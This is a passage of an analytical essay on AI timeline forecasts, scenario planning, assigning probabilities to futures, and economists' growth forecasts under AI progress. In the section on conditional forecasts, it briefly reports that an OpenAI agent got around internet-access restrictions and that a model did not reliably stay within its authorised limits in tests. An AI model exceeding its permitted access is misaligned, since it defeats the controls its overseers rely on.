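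The newest revision, *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, published on 10 November, is also the sharpest. In it, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 and give a 35–65% chance of AGI before 2028. Their main evidence is METR's estimate that progress at Anthropic has roughly doubled in speed. They calculate that AI's help alone has made progress there 1.7 times as fast, which would put this acceleration five months ahead of the schedule in *AI 2027*. Less than three months earlier, even Kokotajlo's version of the model gave less than a 4% chance of such a speed-up by November.

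The group then kept only the runs of its model that matched the new estimate. In these runs, the median date for a superhuman AI researcher is February 2027. Simpler extrapolations give dates from July 2027 to mid-2028, but several rely on Anthropic's own figures and so are not independent.

Filtering the runs in this way treats METR's estimate as correct. When a model has given a result such a low probability, the measurement may be wrong, or the model may be wrong in ways that filtering can't fix. METR would not be surprised by a total speed-up from 1.3 to 3, and it measured progress by scores on well-specified tests. Mother Jones reports that Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, agrees that AI speeds up the company's research but says "it's hard to say exactly how much". The evidence justifies earlier dates, but moving Lifland's median by about three years relies heavily on one partly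 redacted report. Zvi, who also shortened his timelines, would be surprised but not shocked if nothing close to a superhuman AI researcher existed by the end of 2028, even without any attempt to slow down.

### "As fast as is technically feasible"

Since August 2026, the group's dates have also been conditional forecasts. They show when AI would reach each milestone if nothing, such as government action, slowed development below the fastest technically feasible pace. The AI Futures Project says it was previously unclear about this. Its documentation implied that the forecasts allowed for such slowdowns, but some members assumed there would be none. The older dates in the table are therefore not strictly comparable with the newer ones.

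The group considers the conditional forecast more informative, because otherwise it would have to mix a judgement about technology with one about politics. But the condition makes the dates earlier than an unconditional forecast would be. Suppose (again with invented numbers) that there is a 60% chance of a superhuman AI researcher by the end of 2027 without a slowdown, a 10% chance with one, and a 30% chance that a slowdown happens. The overall chance is

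0.7 × 60% + 0.3 × 10% = 45%

The milestone is then likely under the condition and unlikely overall.

Companies began to break the condition almost at once. On 18 August, two days after the group published its forecasts, OpenAI announced that it had paused some reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks. It also held back its largest planned run until 28 August, according to its *Path to Astra* (2026). In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), Anthropic reported pausing its riskier training environments for several weeks.

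In September, OpenAI paused training of its most capable models after an agent got around restrictions on internet access (Press Trust of India, *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs*, 2026). It then shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised limits in internal tests, according to Reuters (*OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*, 2026).

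The training pauses matter more to the forecasts than the shelved release, because the milestones concern what a company's AI can do, whether or not the public can use it. But pauses of a few weeks are short compared with the years of uncertainty in the forecasts, so they could explain a small miss, not a large one.

The pauses also suggest that slowdowns don't happen at random. OpenAI stopped because its agents had become capable enough to cause serious trouble. If fast progress makes pauses more likely, the condition will tend to fail in the futures where AI would otherwise have arrived early, and the gap between the conditional and unconditional dates will be larger than in the example. The group covers deliberate slowdowns in a separate scenario, *AI 2040*, which is partly normative and shows the American government acting as the group hopes it would.

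### What detail costs, and what it makes possible

Every detail in a story lowers the probability that the whole story is true. If a story contains twenty claims, and each has a 90% chance of being true given the ones before it, the chance that all are true is 0.9²⁰, or about 12%. Lifland accepts this. The team tried to choose the most likely course for the main points, such as the timing and the government's involvement, and filled in the rest knowing that much of it would be wrong. He recalls giving only about a 10 or 20% chance to the particular goals that the AI systems develop in the story.

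Choosing the most likely event every time can also make a story less realistic. If a dramatic event has a 3% chance of happening each month, leaving it out seems sensible in any given month, but it has a 52% chance of happening at least once in two years. Lifland thinks *AI 2027* probably contained too few surprises. Adding some would have made its overall course more realistic, but would also have given critics more improbable events to point to.

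Adding detail makes a story less likely to come true, but it also lets readers check the story against events. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) compares the scenario's first months with what happened. The table includes SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software faults.

| | *AI 2027* | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Best SWE-bench Verified score by mid-2025, from 72% | 85% | 74.5% |
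| Leading company's annualised revenue in 2025 | $18 billion | About $20 billion |
| Leading company worth $500 billion | June 2025 | October 2025 |

They concluded in February that progress on the measurable quantities was about 65% as fast as in the story. By August, with more data, they estimated 70–90%. The story had described early coding agents well, but it was apparently wrong in predicting that the Chinese government would bring the country's AI projects together by mid-2026.

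These percentages depend on what the graders count. In February the average over individual predictions was 75%, higher than the average over categories. Time horizons grew 4% faster than in a typical run of the original model, but a third slower than in the published graph, which contained an error. The newsletter Second Thoughts objects that the 65% mostly reflects measures such as benchmark scores and data centres. It reports that the group's own estimate of uplift, which is closer to what drives the story, was only 17% of the prediction. The group points out in reply that AI companies' revenue has since overtaken the story's figures, which suggests that customers find the systems useful. But the real-world task lengths that Naam collected fall well short of the scenario.

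So far, the grading mostly covers the gradual part of the story. *AI 2027* is a fast scenario because it claims that AI will take over AI research in 2027 and compress years of progress into months. Accurate revenue forecasts for 2025 are weak evidence for that claim. METR's estimate of the speed-up at Anthropic is more directly relevant.

### Preparing for the early case

The best argument for a fast main story is that a fast case would leave little time to respond, which matters even if it isn't the most likely case. If AGI arrives in 2027, governments will have to rely on whatever they prepared beforehand, but if it arrives in 2040, they will have years to see it coming. Lifland makes a similar point about how quickly AI might go from automated coding to superintelligence. He considers a slow path plausible but less pressing, because people could still respond along the way. Alexander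 said at the launch that the team didn't feel safe ruling the fast case out.

This is a good reason to publish a fast scenario, but it doesn't justify leaving readers with only that one. The authors hoped others would write alternatives and offered thousands of dollars in prizes for the best. Some people submitted scenarios, but few were good, and Lifland was disappointed with the results. Readers who wanted an equally detailed account of slower progress therefore had little to choose from.

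The title made the imbalance worse. Lifland says the name *AI 2027* led many people to focus on the date more than the team had expected, and annoyed some who learned that 2027 wasn't the authors' median. He still thinks the attention did good overall, because many readers came to see that AGI could arrive soon. They could have learned that from a story without a year in its title, with less risk to the authors' credibility if 2027 passed without an intelligence explosion.

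## Should scenarios carry probabilities?

*AI 2027* was meant as an unusually fast case, with about a one in five chance of progress at least that quick. An official who knows this can use the scenario sensibly. The British and OECD teams deliberately gave no probabilities for their scenarios, for respectable reasons. Whether that was wise depends largely on what the scenarios are for.

### Reasons to leave them out

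Hobbs and colleagues decline to give odds because the future of AI is so uncertain. Their interviewees were so unsure that an average of their answers would look more precise than any of them claimed to be. The interviewees also warned of possible developments that nobody has thought of yet. The four OECD scenarios don't cover every possibility, so even a confident forecaster would need a fifth category for everything else to make the probabilities sum to 100%.

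The Government Office for Science puts likelihood outside the scope of its report and argues that deep uncertainty, unlike risk, can't be resolved by collecting data or calculating probabilities. An insurer can estimate the risk of house fires from a long record of fires, but there is no comparable record for the arrival of human-level AI. The claim about data is too strong, though. New evidence about AI between 2023 and 2026 led British officials to raise the lowest capability they considered plausible for 2030, so data at least narrowed the range.

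Lempert, Nakicenovic and colleagues (2004), in *Characterizing Climate-Change Uncertainties for Decision-Makers*, define deep uncertainty more fully. It exists when decision-makers don't know, or can't agree on, at least one of the following:

- the model of how the system works
- the probabilities of the model's inputs, and how those inputs depend on one another
- the values by which to rank the outcomes.

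AI arguably meets all three conditions. Economists disagree about how automation affects wages, and forecasters disagree about how fast AI will improve. People who agreed on both could still disagree about whether a 32% gain in GDP is worth 18% unemployment among office workers, and probabilities can't resolve that disagreement.

Lempert and colleagues also think estimated probabilities can do harm. If the estimates are wrong, a government may spend its money on too narrow a set of dangers. Officials tend to believe the experts whose numbers fit their own priorities. They may also treat a number that summarises opinion as a measurement, an error that the philosopher Alfred North Whitehead called the "fallacy of misplaced concreteness".

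Forecasts of AGI are especially hard to check, because AGI can first arrive only once and hasn't yet. Sarma and colleagues cite an analysis of 95 predictions about AI timelines, which found that experts' forecasts looked no different from those of non-experts or from past predictions that had already failed. Someone who predicts next year's test scores well may still be bad at predicting when AGI will arrive.

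Publishing a forecast can also change the outcome. Moore's law began as an observation about computer chips, but manufacturers adopted it as a timetable, and Gordon Moore called it "more or less a self-fulfilling prophecy". Publishing high odds of rapid AI progress could similarly attract investment that speeds it up. A vivid story without odds could have the same effect, so this is a reason to take care when publishing any forecast or scenario.

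### Only classes of futures can have useful odds

Every added detail makes a story less likely, so a narrative as detailed as the government scenarios has almost no chance of coming true exactly as written. The chance that a continuous quantity will take one exact value, such as a time horizon of exactly 24 days in mid-2030, is practically zero, however good the reasoning behind that figure.

A forecaster can only give useful odds for a class of futures, such as every future in which the horizon falls within a certain range. Hobbs and colleagues do call their scenarios "classes", but they describe each one by typical values and don't mark where it ends and the next begins. Their horizons for 2030 are about 4 hours in "Progress Stalls", 48 hours in "Progress Slows" and 584 hours in "Progress Continues". One way to set the boundaries is to put them halfway between these values, measured in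 doublings:

√(4 × 48) ≈ 14 hours

√(48 × 584) ≈ 167 hours, or about a week

"Progress Slows" would then cover every horizon from 14 hours to a week. Forecasters could give that class a probability and check it later, if the tests included long enough tasks. The lower boundary matters a great deal, because METR's central estimate was already 12 hours in February 2026. With a boundary of 10 hours instead of 14, "Progress Stalls" would have been nearly impossible from the start.

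The British scenarios are harder to turn into classes because they vary on six uncertainties. If all 15,625 combinations of scores were equally likely, the five that officials chose would have a combined probability of 0.03%. To form classes, officials would have to assign every other combination to the scenario it most resembles, although they expect the real future to mix several. Any probabilities would also depend on the implausible assumption that the British government takes no new action.

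### Reasons to include them

Despite these difficulties, a government deciding how much to spend on guarding against a danger has to consider both how bad the outcome would be and how likely it is. A flood wall that is worth building against a flood expected once every 20 years may be a waste of money against one expected once every 10,000 years, even if the water would rise just as high.

People who receive no probabilities may also make up their own. Lempert and colleagues report that some climate scientists wanted official probabilities because they expected decision-makers to make politically motivated guesses without them. A minister who would rather not spend money on retraining can plan for "Slow Burn" and correctly point out that the government's own experts consider it plausible.

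Calling a future "plausible" involves a judgement of likelihood. The Government Office for Science treats possible, plausible and probable futures as different things. One could defend this distinction by saying that a future is plausible if there is a believable path to it, but that still depends on likelihood, because a path is believable only if none of its steps is too improbable. Authors who call a future plausible have therefore judged its chance high enough to deserve attention, without saying how high it is.

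British officials also make predictions in their key findings, although their report leaves likelihood out of its scope. They write that AI capabilities "will continue to increase", that AI systems will "likely" operate with more autonomy by 2030, and that a few companies are expected to keep dominating the frontier. These forecasts have no probabilities attached, so one reader may take "likely" to mean 60% and another 95%, and nobody can later work out how well calibrated the forecasts were.

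These arguments show that planners need some judgement of likelihood, but not that scenario writers should publish an exact percentage for every scenario. Writers could say that rapid progress has "at least a 10% chance", which would rule out much wishful thinking without requiring much precision.

### The climate dispute of 2001

Climate scientists had a similar argument a quarter of a century ago. In 2000 the United Nations' Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) published its *Special Report on Emissions Scenarios*. The report used six computer models to produce 40 scenarios of greenhouse-gas emissions in the twenty-first century, grouped into four families. It called its six illustrative scenarios "equally sound" and argued that nobody could assign a likelihood to any of the 40. One reason it gave was that models always leave things out because of gaps in knowledge, a kind of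 uncertainty the IPCC considered impossible to quantify even in principle.

The climate scientist Stephen Schneider disagreed. In *What is 'dangerous' climate change?* (2001), published in *Nature* in May, he argued that the fight against global warming has to start by assessing how likely it is. Grubler and Nakicenovic, who had both worked on the emissions report, replied in July. In *Identifying dangers in an uncertain climate* (2001), they argued that researchers should study all the potential outcomes and not try to guess which is most likely.

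The case for assigning probabilities was stronger for climate sensitivity than for emissions. Climate sensitivity, a measure of how much the planet warms when carbon dioxide increases, is a property of the physical world. Researchers had estimated a probability distribution for it by comparing a simple climate model with temperatures since 1856, and the result was much wider than the IPCC's range. Emissions depend on population, technology and politics, which influence one another and can change character over a century. Emissions also depend on what governments do after reading the scenarios.

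Nakicenovic had himself helped derive probability distributions for technological change. In their 2004 essay, he, Lempert and their co-authors accept that such work helps show which uncertainties matter most. But they consider it unwise to base policy on these distributions, because the twenty-first century may differ from the twentieth as much as the twentieth did from the nineteenth.

In its next major assessment, the IPCC (2007) defined scenarios, which "do not ascribe likelihoods", separately from "probabilistic futures", which do. Probabilistic futures can be conditional on stated assumptions, and their probabilities can be imprecise or expressed in words. The IPCC also noted that researchers were increasingly producing probabilistic accounts of the climate and society and estimating the chance that damage would exceed a given threshold.

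The definitions accommodated both sides but didn't resolve the dispute. *Global-Change Scenarios*, a 2007 review for the American government led by Edward Parson, still counted whether, when and how to assign probabilities among the serious challenges raised by the 2000 scenarios. But it dismissed as insignificant a much more publicised complaint, that the scenarios overstated emissions growth because of how they compared incomes.

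Probabilities alone might not have made climate scenarios much more useful. In *Useful global-change scenarios*, Parson (2008) described the connection between the scenarios and decisions as "weak and indirect", and attributed this to the large number and variety of people who might use the scenarios. For example, a coastal engineer and a treaty negotiator need different information, whether or not it includes probabilities.

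AI scenario writers could divide the problem in a similar way. They could give odds for what AI will be able to do with a given amount of computing power, and treat the amount that companies and governments allow as a scenario. The AI Futures Project already does something like this when it forecasts progress assuming that nothing slows it down. But the division is less clean for AI than for the climate, because the link between computing power and useful abilities is a pattern in recent data rather than well-understood physics.

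### Testing policies against many futures

Lempert and two colleagues, Steven Popper and Steven Bankes, developed a way to make decisions without first agreeing on probabilities. They set out robust decision making in *Shaping the Next One Hundred Years*, a 2003 book from RAND. Analysts usually estimate the probabilities of different futures and then rank policies by their expected results, which Lempert and colleagues call "predict-then-act". In robust decision making, they start with the policies and look for the futures in which each one fails:

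1. They run each policy through computer models under a large number of different assumptions.
2. They pick out the runs in which a policy does badly compared with the alternatives and look for what those runs have in common.
3. They search for cheap additions to the policy, or hedges, that would protect it in those cases.
4. They calculate how likely the remaining bad cases would have to be before a different policy became the better choice.

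In predict-then-act, analysts might run a model thousands of times with random inputs and report how probable each outcome is. In robust decision making, they sort the same runs by whether the policy worked.

Lempert and Michael Schlesinger applied this approach to cuts in greenhouse-gas emissions. They found that the choice of near-term strategy depended mainly on two uncertainties, the probability of severe climate damage and the probability of large swings in the climate. They could then show how high those probabilities would have to be to justify abandoning the strategy they proposed. Officials still had to judge the two probabilities but could stop arguing about the other uncertainties, which made little difference to the choice.

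A labour ministry could do the same with the economic model by Korinek and colleagues, looking for the simulations in which a planned unemployment fund runs out of money. Unemployment in the model depends heavily on how quickly wages adjust, so the ministry would probably find that wages as well as AI affect whether the fund lasts. It could then consider a hedge, such as a standing right to borrow if claims exceed a certain level.

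Robust decision making still requires judgement. Analysts choose the models, the range of each input and the policies to compare, and a policy may look robust only because they left out a future in which it would fail. The labour ministry's test, for instance, would miss any failure caused by rapid progress in robotics, which the model excludes. Lempert and colleagues acknowledge all this and call their approach more subjective in many respects, because decision-makers must choose openly which dangers they will remain exposed to. They consider predict-then-act more useful when science can define the problem well or when there are few ways to hedge.

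### When the odds change the decision

Suppose a government must decide whether to build a large system of wage insurance and retraining before it knows how many jobs AI will displace. The table gives invented figures for the total cost of each choice in billions of pounds, including the programme and the harm it fails to prevent. Regret is how much more a choice costs than the best choice for that future.

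| | Little displacement | Moderate displacement | Mass displacement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of building now | 6 | 7 | 12 |
| Cost of waiting | 0 | 5 | 40 |
| Regret from building now | 6 | 2 | 0 |
| Regret from waiting | 0 | 0 | 28 |

Under the minimax regret rule, the government chooses the policy whose largest regret is smallest. The largest regret is 6 if it builds now and 28 if it waits, so it builds now. It doesn't need any probabilities to decide this.

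To compare expected costs, it does. With chances of 60% for little displacement, 35% for moderate and 5% for mass displacement, the expected costs are

building: 0.60 × 6 + 0.35 × 7 + 0.05 × 12 = 6.65

waiting: 0.60 × 0 + 0.35 × 5 + 0.05 × 40 = 3.75

and the government should wait. With chances of 50%, 30% and 20%, building costs 7.5 and waiting 9.5, so it should build.

If p is the probability of mass displacement, s of little displacement and m of moderate displacement, the two policies have the same expected cost when

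28p = 6s + 2m

The break-even value of p, the probability of mass displacement, depends on how the remaining probability is divided between little and moderate displacement. It is 17.6% if the remainder is all on little displacement and 6.7% if it is all on moderate displacement. The government should wait if p is below 6.7% and build if p is above 17.6%, however the remainder is divided.

Two advisers who put the chance of mass displacement at 25% and 60% should both recommend building, because both estimates are above the break-even point. Advisers who say 5% and 20% should give opposite advice, even though their estimates are closer together, because the break-even point lies between them. More precise odds are therefore useful mainly when experts' estimates fall on both sides of that point.

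Minimax regret doesn't require analysts to agree on probabilities, but they still have to judge which futures are likely enough to include. Under this rule, the government would build now even if mass displacement had a one-in-a-million chance. If the analysts dropped that column as implausible, waiting would do at least as well as building now in every remaining future. The decision therefore depends entirely on whether they include it.

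Finding a third policy may help more than refining the odds. For example, the government might be able to pass the legislation and also run a small version of the scheme, ready to expand. The total cost would be 2 with little displacement, 5 with moderate displacement and 17 with mass displacement. This policy's largest regret would be only 5. It would also have the lowest expected cost whenever the chance of mass displacement is between 8% and 28%, whatever the odds of the other two futures. Advisers who put that chance at 10% and 25% could then agree on the policy without agreeing on the odds. Robust decision making is largely a search for policies like this one.

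### RAND's advice, and how to divide the money

In their RAND report, Sarma and colleagues similarly advise governments to use AGI forecasts to structure scenarios, not as "point estimates to optimize around". They say AGI calls for thorough planning even if officials think it unlikely, as does a conflict over Taiwan or an attack like that of 11 September 2001.

Sarma and colleagues then sort policies by how much each depends on when AGI arrives. Technical expertise in government and the ability to test AI systems would be useful whether AGI comes in 2030 or 2050. Strict safety requirements in the near future make sense only if AGI may come soon, while a wait-and-see approach to jobs assumes it will come later. For security, they recommend assuming the shorter of the plausible timelines. Help for displaced workers can be based on measured job losses, but the systems to deliver it take years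 to set up, so they have to exist beforehand.

According to RAND's disclosure, GPT-5.1, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 drafted most of the report. The researchers checked every reference and corrected errors, including citations to papers that don't exist. They saw no sign that the models' errors pushed the analysis in one direction. Still, they recommend that forecasting institutions be independent of the organisations whose futures they predict, and the companies that made all three models are among those organisations. This is a reason to be cautious about the report's summary of the field, but readers can judge its planning advice by its arguments.

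The comparison with defence works well for contingency plans, which are cheap to write. A government can have one plan for Taiwan and another for a terrorist attack without deciding which is more likely. But it can't spend the same money on both warships and airport security, so whenever it divides a budget between dangers, it acts as if it had some view of their relative odds. Suppose an extra million pounds would prevent the same fraction of the harm from either of two dangers, and one would do five times as much harm as the other. An official who thinks the extra million would do equal good in either place is treating the more harmful danger as one fifth as likely as the other.

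Sarma and colleagues recognise part of this problem. They warn that a common argument for preparing early, that too little preparation would do far more harm than too much, could justify "almost any level of precautionary spending" if taken to extremes. Premature regulation, for example, could burden small companies more than large ones and discourage research, and nobody can count the discoveries lost as a result. In the worked example, waiting could cause nearly five times as much regret as building now, but building now is still the worse choice if mass displacement has only a 5% chance.

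They answer by favouring measures that help in every scenario. That is a good way to choose the first few investments, particularly cheap ones, but it doesn't settle how much a government should spend on each, or what it should do about expensive measures that help only in some futures, such as income support for millions of displaced workers. Sarma and colleagues themselves choose among futures when they mostly assume that AI progress will continue. They call a long stagnation plausible and say it would substantially change the strategic picture, but they don't develop that scenario in detail.

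A budget office could do without a full set of probabilities. It could work out the break-even probability for each expensive measure and ask forecasters whether the true figure is higher or lower. Forecasters who can't agree on whether the chance of mass displacement is 20% or 50% may well agree that it is above a break-even probability of 18%. For a contingency plan that takes a few officials a month to write, the break-even probability will usually be so low that the office doesn't need to ask.

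## What odds do forecasters give when they are asked?

A budget office needs someone's forecast to judge whether a danger is more likely than its break-even probability. The most thorough collection of such forecasts for AI and the economy is the survey by Karger and colleagues, which ran from October 2025 to February 2026 and took respondents eight hours on average. The respondents were 69 economists, 52 AI experts (27 from industry and 25 from policy research), 401 members of the American public and 38 superforecasters, people with an unusually accurate record in forecasting tournaments.

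### Three stories become three categories

The survey describes what AI might be able to do by the end of 2030:

- In the slow scenario, AI reviews scientific literature as well as a capable PhD student, and robots can unload dishwashers in some homes.
- In the moderate scenario, AI can do almost all freelance software jobs that take an experienced person five days, and robotaxis can drive anywhere a person can.
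- In the rapid scenario, AI compresses years of research into months or days and outperforms all freelance programmers, paralegals and customer service agents. Robots can help in any home or factory in the world.

Karger and colleagues asked forecasters for the probability that a panel of experts would judge each of three scenarios to be the best overall match for reality in 2030. They did not ask for the chance that a scenario would come true in every detail. Every possible 2030 has a closest match, so the three probabilities have to sum to 100%. Each scenario represents all the outcomes that are closer to it than to the other two. The slow and rapid categories have no outer limit, so slow would include AI progress stopping in 2026 and rapid would include superintelligence.

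This method leaves it somewhat unclear what the odds refer to. If AI outperforms lawyers and programmers in 2030 but robots still struggle to wash dishes, the panel might choose "moderate" or "rapid", depending on how much weight it gives to robots. The probability that AI will surpass people at most cognitive work could therefore be a good deal higher than the probability of the rapid scenario.

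### The odds

The table gives each group's average probabilities.

| | Slow | Moderate | Rapid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 38.6% | 47.4% | 14.0% |
| AI experts | 38.1% | 45.9% | 16.1% |
| Superforecasters | 45.0% | 42.4% | 12.6% |
| General public | 40.8% | 41.0% | 18.1% |

The groups gave similar odds, and AI experts are hardly more confident of rapid progress than economists. Individuals differ much more. A quarter of economists gave the slow scenario less than a 17% chance, and another quarter gave it at least 60%. An official who consulted only one economist could easily get a forecast far from the average.

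### Growth in each scenario

Respondents also forecast economic growth in each scenario and growth overall. The figures are medians for average annual GDP growth over five years.

| | Slow | Moderate | Rapid | Unconditional |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economists, 2025–29 | 2.0% | 2.6% | 3.3% | 2.5% |
| Economists, 2045–49 | 2.0% | 2.8% | 3.5% | 2.5% |
| AI experts, 2025–29 | 2.3% | 3.0% | 3.7% | 2.5% |
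| AI experts, 2045–49 | 2.6% | 4.0% | 5.3% | 3.0% |
| Superforecasters, 2025–29 | 2.2% | 2.6% | 3.7% | 2.5% |
| Superforecasters, 2045–49 | 2.2% | 2.6% | 4.0% | 2.5% |
| Public, 2025–29 | 2.0% | 2.7% | 3.5% | 2.4% |
| Public, 2045–49 | 2.2% | 3.0% | 4.5% | 3.0% |

The abstract of the paper by Karger and colleagues gives growth of "around 4%" under rapid progress. This is the median forecast for 2045–49 among economists and AI experts combined. The often-quoted 3.5% is the median for economists alone.

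Because small differences in growth add up over decades, the economists' forecasts imply an American economy in 2050 that is 25% larger under rapid progress than under their unconditional forecasts. Under rapid progress, they also expect the share of adults who have or want a job to fall from about 62% to 55% by 2050. Under slow progress they expect it to fall to 59.2%, mainly because the population is ageing. The gap of 4.2 percentage points between the two scenarios corresponds to about 11 million people, which Karger and colleagues round to 10 million. This gap isn't a clean estimate of AI's effect, because worlds with rapid and slow AI progress would probably differ in other ways too.

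Most of these people would leave the labour force rather than look for work, so economists expect unemployment of only 6% in 2050 even with rapid progress. They also expect the richest tenth of households to own 80% of the country's wealth by then, a share last seen in 1939, according to Karger and colleagues.

### Weighting growth by the odds

If the economists' forecasts are consistent, their growth figures for the three scenarios, weighted by the odds, should come close to their unconditional forecast:

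2025–29: 0.386 × 2.0 + 0.474 × 2.6 + 0.140 × 3.3 ≈ 2.5%

2045–49: 0.386 × 2.0 + 0.474 × 2.8 + 0.140 × 3.5 ≈ 2.6%

The unconditional forecast is 2.5% for both periods, which is close to the weighted average. The match is worse for AI experts, whose weighted average is 2.8% for 2025–29 and 3.7% for 2045–49, compared with unconditional medians of 2.5% and 3.0%.

That doesn't prove that the AI experts contradicted themselves, because the rule applies to one person's means, and the survey reports medians. Someone who gives a 90% chance to growth of about 2% and a 10% chance to growth of 12% has a median of about 2% but a mean of 3%. Taking the median across people causes a further mismatch, as three invented forecasters show:

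| | Chance of rapid progress | Growth otherwise | Growth if rapid | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | 10% | 2% | 3% | 2.1% |
| Ben | 20% | 2% | 4% | 2.4% |
| Cara | 60% | 2% | 12% | 8.0% |

Each forecaster is consistent. But their average chance of rapid progress is 30%, and their median growth forecasts are 2% without it and 4% with it, which gives a weighted average of 2.6%. Their median overall forecast is 2.4%. Cara's high odds raise the average probability, while the median doesn't depend on how far her growth forecast is from the others. The gap in the AI experts' forecasts is in the same direction, so a minority like Cara may explain part of it.

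Some respondents gave inconsistent forecasts. The researchers checked that each person's odds summed to 100% and that the conditional forecasts were compatible with the unconditional ones, and invited people to correct their answers. When they later fitted a full probability distribution to each person's growth forecasts for 2025–29, they still had to drop 7% of the economists and 38% of the public because the results were incoherent. The fitting method may have caused some of those cases.

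In this calculation, the odds have little effect on the economists' growth forecast. If the chance of rapid progress doubled to 28% and the chances of the other two scenarios shrank in proportion, the weighted average for 2025–29 would rise by only about 0.14 percentage points. The forecast would change much only if the economists revised their estimates of how rapid progress would affect growth.

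### What economists disagree about

This is also the main result of the paper's analysis of disagreement. For each economist, Karger and colleagues estimated one distribution of outcomes under rapid progress and another for the slow and moderate scenarios combined. They then pooled the distributions and divided the total variance into four parts:

| Source of variance among economists | GDP growth, 2025–29 | Labour force participation, 2050 |
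|---|---|---|
| Each economist's uncertainty within a scenario | 78.7% | 56.7% |
| Disagreement between economists within a scenario | 16.1% | 39.7% |
| Each economist's uncertainty due to differences between scenarios | 4.9% | 3.5% |
| Disagreement due to differences between scenarios | 0.3% | 0.2% |

The last row represents disagreement about how fast AI will progress, and its value is tiny. An economist at the lower quartile gives rapid progress about a 7% chance, and one at the upper quartile gives it 20%. If both think it would add one percentage point to growth, their overall forecasts differ by only 0.13 points. But when asked to assume rapid progress, the middle half of economists forecast growth of between 2.9% and 4.5%.

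The economist Tom Cunningham had reached the opposite conclusion in 2025, that forecasters disagreed mainly about future AI capabilities and much less about economics. The two views conflict less than they seem to, because the "rapid" scenario has no upper limit. One economist may imagine AI that only just qualifies while another imagines far more capable AI, and the analysis then counts their disagreement as economic. Karger and colleagues acknowledge this problem but think its effect was limited, because respondents' written explanations suggest that they understood the scenarios in broadly similar ways.

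Combining the slow and moderate scenarios also hides some disagreement about capabilities. This probably matters little for growth, because the economists' medians for the two are only 0.6 points apart. The conclusion seems sound for the people surveyed, but it may not hold for a debate that includes people who expect superintelligence within two years, since a sample of 69 economists would contain few of them.

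Most economists would be very unsure about growth even if they knew which scenario would occur. This uncertainty, rather than disagreement between economists, accounts for the largest part of the variance. For 2045–49 under rapid progress, the median economist's 80% range for growth runs from 1% to 7%.

### Why 3.3% and not 15%

In the Anthropic Institute's extreme scenario, growth reaches 15.4%, more than four times the 3.3% that economists forecast for rapid progress. Much of the difference arises because the 15.4% is for the final year before 2030, while the 3.3% is an average over five years that began before most of AI's effect on growth. If growth was about 2% a year until mid-2026, the extreme scenario's average over the same five years is a little under 8%.

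The capabilities also arrive at different times. Respondents had to assume that AI would reach the rapid level by the end of 2030, but the growth figure covers growth only through the end of 2029. In the extreme scenario, AI already does 30% of all work by the start of 2030.

| | Economists, rapid progress | Extreme scenario |
|---|---|---|
| Average growth, 2025–29 | 3.3% | Just under 8% |
| Unemployment, 2030 | 6% | 11.9% |
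| Labour's share of income, 2030 | 52%, from 55.5% | 45%, from 60% |
| Use of AI, 2030 | Helps in 24% of working hours | Does 30% of work |
| Capable robots | Included | Excluded |

The two figures also rest on different assumptions. The extreme scenario assumes wide use of AI, almost complete automation of the tasks it handles and no new tasks for people. The survey specifies only what AI can do, so the economists had to judge how widely firms would use it and allow for recessions, trade wars and anything else that might affect growth. In their written explanations, they most often pointed to slow and uneven adoption, noting that electricity and computers took decades to raise productivity. Others mentioned shortages of power, chips and data centres.

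Slower adoption could account for much of the remaining gap. If AI spread as it does in the modest scenario, growth in the extreme scenario would average a little over 4%. But with rapid AI progress, the economists expect AI to help with 24% of working hours in 2030, up from about 3% in 2024. That is close to the 30% in the extreme scenario, though hours with some help from AI are a looser measure than work that AI does.

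The bigger difference may be how much each use of AI achieves. In the extreme scenario, AI more than doubles productivity on the tasks it handles and does 90% of them without a person. The economists expect total factor productivity to grow by 2% a year with rapid progress and 1% with slow progress. Over five years that adds up to a gain of about 5%, compared with 13% in the extreme scenario.

None of this explains the forecast for 2045–49. By then firms would have had 15 years or more to adopt AI that outperforms people at most cognitive and physical work, yet the median economist still expects growth of only 3.5%. Some respondents may not have taken the scenario literally. Karger and colleagues also suggest that the survey's prominent display of historical data may have drawn forecasts too close to the past. The economists' caution about the 2020s has good historical support, but their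 forecast for the 2040s makes sense only if some obstacle lasts for decades, and adoption lags alone are unlikely to be that obstacle.

A quarter of the AI experts expected economic growth of at least 10% a year in 2045–49 under rapid AI progress, but no group's median was close to the 30% that some writers on explosive growth have discussed.

### European odds from four drivers

Organisations can also attach probabilities to scenarios without a survey. The appliedAI Institute's *Preparing for the Age of AI*, a guide for European decision-makers with evidence up to early 2026, does this for three projections of AI capability over 36 months:

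- "Plateau" (5%): AI improves only marginally, and most change comes from wider use of existing systems.
- "Continued Pace" (50%): AI keeps improving at roughly the rate of recent years.
- "Accelerated" (45%): progress compounds, and very powerful systems become possible.

The institute looked at four drivers of progress: new architectures and training methods, the ability of AI agents to work alone, the automation of AI research, and robotics. For each driver, it described what the three projections would look like and compared those descriptions with benchmark results, company reports and expert opinion. It then combined its assessments by "structured judgment", without a formula. It gave the drivers roughly equal weight, except that the automation of AI research was the deciding factor between the two faster projections.

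The appliedAI Institute explains its reasoning, but parts of it are weak. It gives "Plateau" only 5% because all four drivers would have to stall at once, which is very unlikely if they are independent. But it also says that the drivers reinforce one another, so a single obstacle could hold back several of them. Its claim that no major expert predicts stagnation is hard to reconcile with the OECD's interviews, in which some experts considered a stall plausible. Its case for 45% relies partly on predictions by the heads of AI companies, who have a commercial interest in high expectations.

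This 45% isn't directly comparable with the economists' 14% because the categories are different. "Accelerated" refers to the speed of progress over three years, while the survey's rapid scenario requires a very high level of ability by the end of 2030, including in robotics. AI progress could accelerate and still match the moderate scenario best. Similarly, the survey's slow scenario allows for considerable progress, so its 39% doesn't contradict a 5% chance of a plateau.

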